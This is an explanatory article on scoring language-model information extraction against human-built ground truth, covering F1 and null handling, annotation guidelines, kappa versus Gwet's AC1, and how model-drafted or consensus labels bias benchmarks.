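# Measuring the accuracy of information extraction by language models against ground truth

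## What is extraction, and what does it mean to score it against ground truth?

Information extraction turns documents written for people to read, such as invoices, contracts, emails and journal articles, into database records. Until recently, clerks and research assistants did most of this work by hand, but large language models now do a growing share of it. The standard way to measure a model's accuracy is to run it on documents for which someone already has the right answers, called the ground truth, and count how often the model's answers match. The result is usually reported as a single percentage.

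Scoring extraction against ground truth is older than language models. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), competitions that the US defence research agency DARPA financed from the late 1980s, teams built programs that read news stories and filled in templates. Chinchor and Sundheim's *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* describes how a scoring program then lined up each template with an "answer key" that people had written. The scoring has changed much less since then than the systems have, and some of the arguments about it go back to those conferences.

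### From a document and a schema to a record

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark from the software company LlamaIndex, write the task as a function:

f: (document, schema) → (structured data, evidence)

The schema is the list of fields to extract. Each field has a name, a type (text, number, date and so on) and a plain-language description of what belongs in it. Some fields hold a single value, while others hold a list of smaller records, such as the line items on an invoice. The evidence is the page, or the exact spot on the page, that supports each value. Many systems return no evidence, and most benchmarks score only the extracted data.

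An accounts department, for example, receives invoices from hundreds of vendors, each with its own layout. It needs the vendor's name, the amount and the due date from each invoice, so one schema works for all of them. Extraction from emails works the same way. *LLMStructBench* (2026) tests models on emails like those sent to an IT support desk or a human resources office, and pairs each email with the record that a correct extraction would produce.

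Scientists extract data too, especially for systematic reviews, which gather every study on a question and combine the results. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the health-research organisation Cochrane, gives reviewers a long checklist of items to take from each study, including the dose, the start and end dates, the country, the source of funding, the number of people randomised to each group and the adverse outcomes. It says the data should "faithfully represent the source in a structured and organized manner". Studies report data in different formats, so reviewers often can't just copy the numbers and have to calculate or convert many of them.

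A record can fit its schema and still contain many wrong values. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark of the same name from Contextual AI, checked schema conformity and field content separately. In one of its five domains, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON (the usual text format for structured records) that conformed to the schema, but the pass rate for field content was 12.5%.

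### An example: one trial report

The trial, journal article and model output in this example are invented. A British journal article reports a trial of methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The trial's primary outcome is DAS28, a standard measure of how active the disease is. The article names no funder and gives no registration number. The table compares the article with the gold record, which is what a careful annotator would make from it, and with the record a model returned.

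| Field | In the report | Gold record | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | methotrexate | methotrexate | methotrexate |
| Dose | 15 mg a week | 15 mg a week | 15 mg a week |
| Number randomised | arms of 60 and 64 patients | 124 | 124 |
| Start date | 3/4/2023 | 2023-04-03 | 2023-03-04 |
| Primary outcome | DAS28 at 24 weeks | DAS28 at 24 weeks | Disease Activity Score in 28 joints, week 24 |
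| Country | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | null |
| Funder | (nothing) | null | Pfizer |
| Registration number | (nothing) | null | null |
| Adverse events (event, patients) | nausea 12, headache 7, rash 3 | nausea, 12; headache, 7; rash, 3 | headache, 7; nausea, 21 |

The gold record is the ground truth for this document. A benchmark contains many documents with gold records; the one by Ferguson and colleagues has 35 documents and 12,867 values in total. The unit of scoring is the cell, which is one field of a document or of a repeated record. The gold record above has fourteen cells, eight from the single fields and six from the adverse events, since each of the three events has a name and a number of patients.

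Two of the fourteen hold null, the correct answer for a field whose value the document does not state. A null in the funder field, for example, means that the article was checked and names no funder. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish an explicit null from a missing key, where the output lacks the field, perhaps because it ended early, but Zhang and colleagues score the two alike.

Several of the gold values differ from the printed text. The number 124 is the sum of the article's two arms and never appears in the article itself. The start date has been normalised, which means rewritten in a standard form, in this case the ISO format of year, month and day. Other values may be normalised to a fixed unit or a code from a controlled list. Without normalisation, "March 28, 2019" and "28 March 2019" would count as different answers, so the scoring program of Zhang and colleagues converts eight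 common date formats to ISO before comparing values. This works for a date like 3/28/2019, which has only one possible reading. The correct reading of 3/4/2023 depends on where the document comes from, and in a British article it is 3 April.

### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring starts by deciding, cell by cell, whether the output matches the gold record. What counts as a match is a large question of its own (does "week 24" equal "at 24 weeks"?), but once someone has settled it, the arithmetic needs only three counts:

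- G, the number of cells that hold a value in the ground truth
- O, the number of cells that hold a value in the output
- C, the number of cells where both hold a value and the values match

From these follow the standard measures:

precision = C / O

recall = C / G

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2C / (O + G)

Precision is the share of returned values that are correct. Recall is the share of values stated in the document that the model returned correctly. Leaving a field blank when the document states its value lowers only recall, while returning a value when the document states none lowers only precision. A wrong value for a field that the document does state lowers both, because the cell is in O and G but not in C.

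F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. Chinchor and Sundheim compare a system with 50% precision and 50% recall to one with 80% precision and 20% recall. The plain average is 50% for both, while F1 is 50% for the first and 32% for the second. The MUC organisers wanted unbalanced systems to score lower because they did not want teams to raise one figure by letting the other fall.

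For example, an invoice schema has 20 fields, and one invoice contains values for 8 of them. A model gets 6 of the 8 right, gets one wrong and returns null for one. For the other 12 fields, it correctly returns null for 11 and makes up a value for one. C is 6, O is 8 and G is 8, so precision, recall and F1 are all 75%.

### Why correct nulls are awkward

That calculation leaves out the 11 correct nulls, which are true negatives in classification terms. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) points out that the number of true negatives can change arbitrarily without affecting F1. If we added a hundred more fields that the invoice does not state, and the model left them all blank, F1 would still be 75%.

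Plain accuracy, the share of all cells that are right, nulls included, is a poor fix because it rises when a schema gains empty fields. On the original 20 fields, the model gets 17 right, or 85%. With the hundred extra empty fields, it gets 117 out of 120, or 97.5%, although it has become no better at reading invoices. A program that returned null for everything would score 60% on the short schema and 93% on the long one. This problem is common in practice because schemas have to cover every document of a type, so they are often long and mostly empty.

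Chinchor and Sundheim left "noncommittal" cells, those blank in both the system's output and the answer key, out of their metrics. They reasoned that a system can leave a field blank either because it has determined that nothing belongs there or because it is unable to fill it. A weak system leaves most of its template empty, so it would get credit for every field that was also empty in the key. Counting these blanks as correct and including them in the denominator of the error measure would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems on one of the MUC-4 test sets, most radically for the immature systems.

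They also conceded that the exclusion might not seem reasonable to someone with an application in mind. A reviewer studying industry funding, for example, needs to know how far to trust a null in the funder column. Classic F1 penalizes an invented funder through lower precision, but it gives no credit for the many articles where the model correctly returned nothing. If a document's correct record is entirely null, a perfect answer has undefined precision and recall, because both are zero divided by zero.

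Zhang and colleagues instead count every single-value field towards both precision and recall. A correct null raises both, and an invented value for a blank field lowers both. On the invoice above, precision, recall and F1 would all be 85%. For single-value fields, all three always equal plain accuracy. Only repeated records can make precision and recall differ, so Zhang and colleagues treat a difference as a sign that a system has dropped records or added extra ones.

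So two benchmarks that both report "F1" can score the same output at 75% and 85%. Leaving out correct nulls seems better for ranking systems, for the reason Chinchor and Sundheim gave. Counting them is closer to what a user of the data experiences, but the score is hard to interpret unless the share of empty cells is reported with it.

### The label, the document and the world

F1 is also symmetric. Swapping the output and the ground truth exchanges O with G and precision with recall, but 2C / (O + G) stays the same. Powers notes that F1 reinvents an older statistic for the agreement between two raters, which treats neither as more reliable than the other. F1 therefore measures only agreement, and the evaluator assumes that any disagreement is the model's fault.

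Strictly, an accuracy figure measures how often the output matches the label, meaning the value that the ground truth holds for a given cell. Readers tend to take it as a measure of how often the output matches the document, and some take it as a measure of how often the output matches the world. The label, the document and the world often agree, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show when they differ.

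The label can be wrong. Suppose the annotator of the trial report had added up the two arms and typed 142 instead of 124. Scoring against that label would count the correct answer as an error and accept 142 as correct.

An output can also be true even though nothing in the document supports it. A model might supply a trial's real registration number from its training data when the article gives none. The label is null, so the cell counts as an error even though the number is correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formalises this distinction for question answering. Under one criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the other, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. The two criteria give different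 results when an answer adds something true that the reference lacks. When automatic labellers applied the first criterion to 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness, most of their errors were correct answers marked as hallucinations.

The stricter criterion is usually right for extraction, and Valjakka and colleagues themselves say that faithfulness is often the intended target when a task supplies its own source. The registration number may be correct, but nobody can confirm it from the article, and the next number the model supplies from memory may be wrong.

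In the reverse case, the extraction is faithful but the document is wrong. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran an error checker built on the language model GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, and human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they checked. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million. An annotator working from that paper would write 30 million, and a model that returned 30 million would be marked correct, though both would be wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the mistakes were minor, and more than half were in the mathematics, so only a minority would appear in an extracted record.

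In medicine, published sources can disagree on the data that reviewers need. Strikić and Pranić (2026), in *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, compared journal articles on 68 trials of COVID-19 drugs with the entries for the same trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. For 35 of the trials (51%), the article and registry disagreed on how many patients had suffered serious adverse events. Even if a model copied the number correctly from every article, its answers would differ from the registry for about half the trials. The registry is not necessarily the better source, since some of the differences may reflect legitimate variation in how events are classified. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* notes that reviewers in that field, too, may not know which source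 to treat as authoritative.

A document can even give two different values for the same fact. The abstract of Strikić and Pranić's paper reports that 11 publications omitted deaths from all causes, but the results section reports 14. Extracting either number would be faithful to part of the paper, but if the ground truth contained only one, the other would be scored as wrong.

Systematic reviewers have procedures for finding errors in the reports they work from. They treat the study, rather than the report, as their unit, and link all the reports of one study so that they can spot discrepancies. Cochrane also requires reviewers to compare the size and direction of the effects that studies report with how the review presents them, to catch typographical errors in the studies' reports as well as errors in data collection. Scoring against ground truth does not check for typographical errors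 in the reports, because the annotator and the model both work from the same page.

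## How do people build a ground-truth set, and what does their disagreement show?

Ground truth usually comes from people who read the documents and record the values, and two careful readers of the same page often record different values. Most projects build a ground-truth set in roughly the same steps, several of which are meant to find and settle these differences before anyone scores a model.

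### From a pile of documents to a frozen test set

The documents should resemble those the system will later process. Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026), in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, tested whether language models could monitor how often medical researchers share their data, register their trials and follow similar practices. They drew articles at random from ten journals, aiming for ten randomised trials, ten meta-analyses and ten other studies from each. PubMed had misclassified some studies, so they needed up to five rounds of drawing to reach 303 articles.

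Selection rules can also narrow what a score covers. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, extracted facts about traffic offences from Slovak verdicts, but kept only verdicts on a single offence, which make up 68% of the 126,795 judgments in their collection. We can infer little from their accuracy figures about the other 32%, where a passage may describe several acts and a model can attach a date to the wrong one.

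Annotators for *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a benchmark of questions about document images, deliberately asked for some items that the document probably lacked. Without such items, a test can't show whether a model makes up values.

Someone then has to choose the fields, and experts differ even on that. For *Schematize* (2026), a system that drafts schemas for legal research, legal experts listed the questions that data from Polish court judgments should answer. On average, one expert's list covered only 53.8% of the questions on another's list for the same research problem, as judged by a language model.

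Field names and descriptions leave many questions unanswered, so annotators also need written guidelines. Ferguson and colleagues gave their annotators the PDF, the schema and detailed instructions for ambiguous cases. The most important rules cover values that the document does not state plainly.

One such rule covers absent values. For *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) built a ground-truth set from 102 papers that introduce machine-learning datasets. Their schema is Croissant, a standard format for describing such datasets, with 30 fields that range from the name and licence to the known biases. They mark a field as null if its value appears only on the dataset's web page and not in the paper.

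Annotators also need a rule for derived values, which they infer from the text. For example, if a drunk-driving verdict does not mention a revoked or missing licence, they need to know whether they may record the licence as valid. If the verdict includes a breath test result, they need to know whether they may record that the driver did not refuse testing. Knap and colleagues found that listing the permitted categories does not settle such questions, and that the schema has to specify which inferences are allowed.

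When a document contradicts itself, the guidelines can rank its parts (for example, by trusting the results section over the abstract) or require annotators to record the conflict. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends storing the printed text separately from the normalised value, and marking unusable fields as illegible, absent, ambiguous or not applicable. With both the text and the value stored, a reviewer can see whether two annotators read "1.250,00 EUR" differently or only converted it differently.

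A pilot shows whether the instructions work. In the *CroissantMiner* pilot, 18 annotators judged the same 15 cells as true or false. Many answers were partly right, so Arda and colleagues switched to three ratings: correct, partially correct and not correct. They also used the pilot to grade the annotators and gave the best ones the hardest fields.

Two people then extract data from each document independently. Knap and colleagues used four law students, two per passage, and Vinatier and colleagues used three master's students after training them on ten articles. Double extraction takes a lot of work, and some projects do it only for a sample. In *A clinical trials corpus annotated with UMLS entities*, two people annotated about 10% of the files. The team had picked a third of those files because they were difficult, so the agreement figure may understate agreement on the whole corpus.

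The *CroissantMiner* annotators instead started with a language model's answers for all 30 fields, which they rated against the paper and corrected. How much such drafts sway annotators is a separate problem. The 22 annotators produced 9,595 ratings for 3,060 cells, with at least three people rating each cell.

A further reviewer then settles the disagreements, a step called adjudication. In Knap and colleagues' study, the adjudicators had not annotated the passages themselves and saw no model output, so a model's answers could not influence the labels used to score it. Arda and colleagues first took a majority vote, which settled 95% of cells, and two authors decided the remaining 154. Adjudication misses any mistake that both annotators make, because the adjudicator sees only their disagreements.

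Finally, the team sets aside test documents that nobody looks at while writing prompts. A prompt adjusted until it works on certain documents is partly fitted to them, so its score on those documents will overstate its accuracy on new ones. Arda and colleagues kept 14 papers for development and 88 for testing. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to schemas. They wrote the schemas for scanned forms from the blank templates and froze them before labelling any filled-in form.

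Vinatier and colleagues refined their prompts by studying errors against the same annotations they later used for scoring. They did not fine-tune any model, and a companion study uses newer articles, but reusing the annotations could still have made the scores in this study somewhat too high.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of cells on which two annotators gave the same answer. It can mislead, because if nearly every correct answer is "no", two people who barely glance at the documents will still agree most of the time. Agreement statistics try to correct for this:

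coefficient = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two common statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, both have this form and differ only in e. For a yes/no field on which the first annotator answers yes in a share a of cases and the second in a share b:

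Cohen's kappa: e = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Gwet's AC1: e = 2q × (1 − q), where q = (a + b) / 2

Cohen's e is the agreement we would expect if both annotators answered at random but each kept their own share of yes answers. Gwet's e assumes that annotators guess only when they are unsure how to classify an item. With K categories, it is the sum of q × (1 − q) over the categories, divided by K − 1, so with two categories it never exceeds 0.5.

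Suppose two annotators check 100 articles for any mention of a preprint version. Preprints are rare in this literature; Vinatier and colleagues found them in only 4 of their 303 articles.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 1 | 2 |
| First annotator: no | 2 | 95 |

The annotators agree on 96 of the 100 articles, so p is 0.96. Each answers yes three times, so a, b and q are all 0.03.

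Kappa: e = 0.0009 + 0.9409 = 0.9418, so kappa = 0.0182 / 0.0582 = 0.31

AC1: e = 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582, so AC1 = 0.9018 / 0.9418 = 0.96

So the same 100 pairs of answers give 0.31 or 0.96. Statisticians call the low value despite high agreement the kappa paradox. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) found it in real data from pairs of raters who interviewed psychiatric patients. One pair agreed on 17 of 19 patients (89%) about antisocial personality disorder, which gave a kappa of 0.441 and an AC1 of 0.870. Another pair agreed on 9 of 10 patients about a different disorder, but one rater never answered yes, so kappa was 0 while AC1 was 0.890. The paper recommends AC1, though Gwet co-wrote it.

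I don't think that makes kappa wrong.

Kappa's low value in the preprint example reflects real disagreement. Of the five articles that at least one annotator marked, both marked only one. That should worry a researcher who wants a list of articles with preprints. AC1 better suits someone who wants to know how often a second reader would confirm a randomly chosen cell. For rare values, it makes sense to report both statistics along with the raw counts.

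Many papers describe kappa in words using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1, because kappa and AC1 give different values for the same data. Arda and colleagues do apply it to AC1, so their AC1 values are a better guide to agreement than the labels.

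### Agreement when nobody has listed the items

Kappa and AC1 both need a fixed list of items for the two annotators to classify. A field like "country" provides one because each document has exactly one cell for it. With an instruction like "list all adverse events", one annotator may find three events and the other four, and there is no fixed list from which to count the events that both correctly left out. Without that count, nobody can calculate chance agreement.

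*Constructing a semantic predication gold standard from the biomedical literature* describes the difficulty of counting possible annotations when annotators mark the words that signal a relation between two medical concepts. If annotators could mark only verbs, the count would be the number of verbs in the sentence. The project allowed other words too, so the number of possible annotations was much larger.

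The usual substitute is F1, with either annotator standing in for the ground truth, because F1 ignores the items that both left out.

It is closely related to kappa. Let both annotators mark A items, the first alone mark B, the second alone mark C, and neither mark D. Then

kappa = 2(AD − BC) / [(A + B)(B + D) + (A + C)(C + D)]

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C)

As D grows, kappa approaches F1. In the preprint example, where D is 95, F1 for the yes answers is 0.33 and kappa is 0.31. Some projects get a value for D by treating every token (a word or part of one) as an item. *An annotated corpus of clinical trial publications supporting schema-based relational information extraction* computes kappa this way, for example. A long entity then affects kappa more than a short one.

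For repeated records, it helps to measure separately whether annotators found the same records and whether they filled them in the same way. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), a paper on mismatches between doctors' notes and hospital database tables, reports an F1 of 0.897 between annotators for finding the entities to check. They agreed on 88.8% of the labels for entities they both found. If a match required both the entity and its label, F1 would be roughly 0.897 × 0.888, or 0.80, so either figure alone overstates the annotators' agreement.

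### What the annotators disagreed about

An average over all fields hides most of what is useful in these statistics. In *CroissantMiner*, the raters were unanimous on 61.5% of cells, but agreement varied enormously by field:

| Field | What it asks | Papers with a gold value | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| isLiveDataset | Is the dataset still being updated? | 100% | 0.96 |
| dataImputationProtocol | How did the creators fill in missing data? | 4% | 0.93 |
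| dataPreprocessingProtocol | How did they clean and format the data? | 94% | 0.46 |
| dataAnnotationAnalysis | How did they analyse the quality of the labels? | 67% | 0.45 |
| publisher | Who published the dataset? | 80% | −0.09 |

The first field has only a few possible answers. The second is almost always null, and the raters easily agreed that the information was missing from the paper. The next two require summarizing material from several parts of a paper, and people differ on what a complete summary contains.

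The raters agreed on the "publisher" field slightly less often than chance would predict. Some took the publisher to be the site that hosts the dataset, some the conference or journal, and some the institution where the creators work. Arda and colleagues blame the schema's definition rather than the raters. The majority vote still produced a gold value, and their scoring program requires an exact match on this field, so a model that names the university gets no credit if most raters chose the conference.

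These figures measure agreement about the model's draft. Two raters who both mark a draft "not correct" count as agreeing, even if they would replace it with different values, so agreement on the values themselves could be lower.

Vinatier and colleagues also had trouble with definitions, even after double extraction and adjudication. Once the models had run, an expert rechecked cells where model and reference disagreed, and corrected 21 of the 66 data-sharing labels, about a third. Most corrections reflected different ideas of what counts as data sharing, and few were oversights. The study counted any declared intention to share, including on request, so two readers could easily label a sentence like "data may be available from the sponsor" differently. The 66 articles were not a random sample, so a third is not the error rate for the whole set.

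### Carelessness, vague definitions and ambiguous texts

Annotators can disagree for several reasons, which call for different responses. Lonkar distinguishes annotator error, ambiguous evidence, an ambiguous schema and a source that contradicts itself.

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to recognise, because an annotator who sees the passage again will usually withdraw the answer. Often the annotator has simply missed something. For verdicts on driving despite a ban, Knap and colleagues asked annotators to record any additional traffic violation. The kappa between human annotators on this field was only 0.10. In 18 of the 21 mismatches, one annotator had recorded a violation and the other had recorded none.

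When a field is vaguely defined, annotators' disagreements cluster in that field and persist when they look again. Each annotator can defend their answer from the same page and instructions. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to models. When several models disagree about a value, they check whether more than one reading of the field is defensible. If so, they treat the schema as faulty and tighten the description. If not, they count the other answers as model failures, and a reviewer settles the value against the page.

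In other cases the definition is clear but the text isn't. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, built a ground-truth set from 2,923 hospital reports on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. A rule-based program could not fit 769 entries into the schema, so two radiologists who had seen no language-model output reviewed them. They agreed on 763 before any discussion. They assigned a value to 647 entries and left the other 122 marked as invalid because the report was contradictory, ambiguous or lacked the information. High agreement between annotators therefore does not mean that every text has an answer.

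A model can also agree with the adjudicated labels more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. For the type of vehicle in the driving-ban verdicts, kappa was 0.348 between the human annotators but 0.876 between the model and the adjudicated labels. The annotators had handled partly anonymised sentences differently, and adjudication appears to have removed much of that inconsistency.

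Consistent answers can also be wrong. Knap and colleagues ran the same model twice on the drunk-driving verdicts. Its two sets of answers about why the police had stopped the driver agreed with a kappa of 0.67, but the kappa between the model and the gold labels was only 0.12.

### What to do when there are two answers

If the definition is vague, the natural remedy is to tighten it. Knap and colleagues did this for the drunk-driving verdicts, then had annotators and a model apply both the old and the new instructions. Their results for four of the seven categorised fields, and for all seven together, were:

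| Field | Kappa between people, old → new | Model accuracy, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.38 → 0.64 | 40% → 92% |
| Licence status | −0.03 → 0.57 | 28% → 66% |
| Refused testing | 0.04 → 0.29 | 51% → 67% |
| Reason for the check | 0.01 → 0.47 | 22% → 16% |
| All seven fields | not reported | 52% → 70% |

Human agreement rose on all seven fields. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the annotators knew the task better by the second round. The model's gain should also be treated with some caution, because the revisions drew on earlier results and the model ran on the same 200 passages both times. On the reason for the check, people agreed more but the model got worse. The new instructions still did not specify whether erratic driving counted as suspected intoxication or as a traffic violation.

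Fixed options also help annotators agree. In a study by Fink and colleagues, eight radiologists used drop-down menus to label CT reports, and their agreement was 0.985 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. But the reports followed a standard template, and ordinary prose would be harder to label.

A strict rule can make annotators agree on an answer that isn't useful. If the guidelines said that "publisher" always means the hosting site, annotators would probably agree, but a user looking for the conference would get the wrong answer. Splitting the field into host, venue and institution seems better, since the annotators were interpreting "publisher" in those three ways.

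When the text supports two readings, a tighter definition may not help. Lonkar recommends recording a set of acceptable values or an explicit "ambiguous" status instead of inventing a single answer. This avoids marking a reasonable reading wrong. But each additional accepted answer makes a lucky guess more likely, and a model that returns one of two accepted values gets full credit even if it doesn't mention the other.

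Another option is to keep every annotator's answer and score the model against the distribution. If two of three annotators chose one value, a model that returned it might get two thirds of a point. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) cite research, including work by Plank and by Cabitza and colleagues, finding that disagreement on subjective tasks is often systematic rather than random. On this view, a majority vote discards information about how different people read a text.

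Gao and colleagues labelled short sentences in eleven languages by what each reveals about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult. A sentence about driving suggests an adult speaker in some countries, but not in those where teenagers may drive. After they refined the guidelines and relabelled the data, agreement between the old and new gender labels, measured by kappa, was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. They had oversampled sentences on which a model disagreed with the old labels, which would tend to lower these figures, but that alone doesn't explain the gap between languages.

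Even so, Gao and colleagues gave every sentence one final label per attribute. A single label is practical because a database field usually holds one value, an accounts department can pay only one amount, and scores are easier to compare when each cell has one correct answer. Most extraction fields are also far less subjective than a speaker's presumed age. If three annotators give two different due dates for an invoice, someone probably misread it, and a distribution would record the mistake as a difference of opinion.

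The case for keeping the distribution of ratings is stronger for fields such as a dataset's biases or social impact, where competent readers can weigh the same passage differently. But three ratings are too few to estimate a distribution well, and a two-to-one split doesn't show whether the third annotator read the passage differently or made a mistake. Keeping the individual answers takes little effort and lets researchers decide later whether to use the distribution or a single gold value. Arda and colleagues publish all their ratings under pseudonymous annotator IDs, so anyone can check whether a gold value was unanimous.

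The last resort is to drop the field or leave the disputed cells out of the score. Zhang and colleagues exclude cells they cannot resolve. This is fairer than scoring against an arbitrary label, but it removes the hardest cases and so tends to raise the reported accuracy. The number of excluded cells is therefore worth reporting. Exclusion also doesn't help a user who needs the field. For fields with low agreement, Arda and colleagues recommend that the dataset's creators approve any extracted value before anyone publishes it.

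## Can models or synthetic documents supply the ground truth?

Many projects can't afford two careful readers for every page, and some documents are too long for anyone to label by hand. One document in LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, a list of a bankrupt company's creditors, is 114 pages long and has 86,242 ground-truth values. A team can save labour by asking people to correct a model's draft, asking them to check only the cells on which several models disagree, or generating the documents from data it already has. These methods are useful, but each biases the ground truth in a different way.

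### Correcting a model's draft

A pre-fill is a model's draft answer that annotators check and correct. The *CroissantMiner* annotators worked from pre-fills by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged the draft fully correct in 83.4% of ratings and replaced it in 376 of the 3,060 cells. The drafts may have been good, but the annotators may also have accepted answers they would not have written themselves. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring.

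Arda and colleagues tested how much the choice of drafting model mattered. Annotators went through ten of the test papers again, this time starting from drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The rules were the same as before. This gave a second gold set of 290 cells, and the team scored the systems against both sets. The scores run from 0 to 1 and average over all fields:

| System | Gold from Sonnet 4.5 drafts | Gold from GPT-5.4 drafts |
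|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.608 | 0.678 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.508 | 0.511 |

GPT-5.4 gained 0.257 and Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.190, although the papers and annotation rules were the same. This is probably because many fields have more than one acceptable answer, and annotators accept whichever one the draft offers. In the "publisher" field, for example, they may accept either the conference or the university. Neither answer is an obvious mistake, but the drafting model gets credit because its choice became the gold value.

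The other systems were much less affected. Ten of them read the whole paper in a single call, as the two drafting models did. Their scores moved by 0.026 on average, and their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.903, where 1 means an identical order). The 11 agentic systems (which split the work into several steps) with scores under both gold sets moved by about 0.044 on average.

Models related to the drafting model also seem to benefit a little. Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.4 Mini by 0.100 when Sonnet 4.5, also an Anthropic model, writes the drafts, but loses by 0.033 when GPT-5.4 writes them. The effect isn't uniform, as Sonnet 4.6's score barely changed. Still, a comparison between two developers' models is hard to trust if a model from one of them drafted the ground truth.

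Ten papers are too few to draw conclusions about individual fields, because each field has at most ten cells and some are nearly always null. The totals also have wide margins (the 95% interval for Sonnet 4.6 under the new gold is 0.627 to 0.749), so small gaps between systems mean little. Some of the change probably comes from ordinary disagreement between annotators. Nobody annotated the ten papers without a draft, so we can't tell which gold set is closer to what unaided readers would write.

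Arda and colleagues checked the ranking in two more ways. They ranked the systems on only the 376 cells that annotators had rewritten, where resembling Sonnet 4.5 gives a system no advantage, and the order correlated at 0.882 with the full ranking. They also had two models paraphrase the free-text gold values for 30 papers, which left the ranking almost unchanged (0.98). The order of the systems seems fairly robust, but the first check doesn't test the effect of bad drafts that annotators accepted. The team sensibly left Sonnet 4.5 out of the ranking. It scored 0.861 on the full test set, against 0.709 for the best ranked system.

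Accepting a draft is also less work than correcting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The participants were online crowdworkers, and trained annotators might be more careful, but the task was ordinary extraction with clear right answers.

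Beck and colleagues also point out that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they all see the same pre-filled answer. If that answer is wrong but plausible, three annotators may all accept it, and the majority vote will be wrong even though they agree. This may explain part of the high agreement on some *CroissantMiner* fields.

Showing annotators a model's suggestions can have a large effect on measured accuracy when the task is subjective. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* to tag themes in quotes from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions shifted the labels considerably, and models scored significantly higher against the assisted labels. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster. Extraction usually leaves less room for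 interpretation than tagging themes, so the shift should be smaller for most fields.

One remedy is to show the model's draft only after the annotator has entered a first judgement, as Gao and colleagues did. The first judgement stays independent, and the draft can still reveal things the annotator missed. In that study, the annotators' precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but their recall was often around 0.5. The team measured this on sentences chosen for disagreement, so recall on the whole set was probably better. The drawback of this approach is that annotators have to do the full task themselves, which is the work that pre-fills are supposed to save.

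Models anchor too, so having another model do the review doesn't solve the problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a wrong label as background information on a classification task. The wrong label blocked 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made and turned about 10% of their correct judgements into errors.

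### Accepting what several systems agree on

Using one model's draft can bias the ground truth towards that model, and an obvious fix is to use several models. Zhang and colleagues did this for all the real business documents in LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* except the scanned forms. They ran extraction systems from different model families on each document and compared the outputs cell by cell. A value or null went into the candidate ground truth if every system returned it.

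Two coding agents, models that can open files and run programs, then separately inspected the PDF for each disputed cell. If both were confident that some systems had misread the page, the cell went into the candidate ground truth as well. A human annotator reviewed only the remaining cells. This saves a lot of work, but no one has to check the cells on which all the systems agreed.

The method can't catch a mistake when all the systems give the same wrong value. Suppose two systems each get 100 of 1,000 cells wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 cells, and they might give the same wrong value on 5 of those. They would then agree on 815 cells, of which 5 (0.6%) are wrong, and the other 185 would go to review.

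Now suppose the two systems tend to fail on the same cells, so that both are wrong on 60 and give the same wrong value on 40 of those. They agree on 900 cells, of which 40 (4.4%) are wrong, and only 100 go to review. The second case looks better to the team because the systems agree more and the reviewers have less to do, but the ground truth contains eight times as many errors as in the first.

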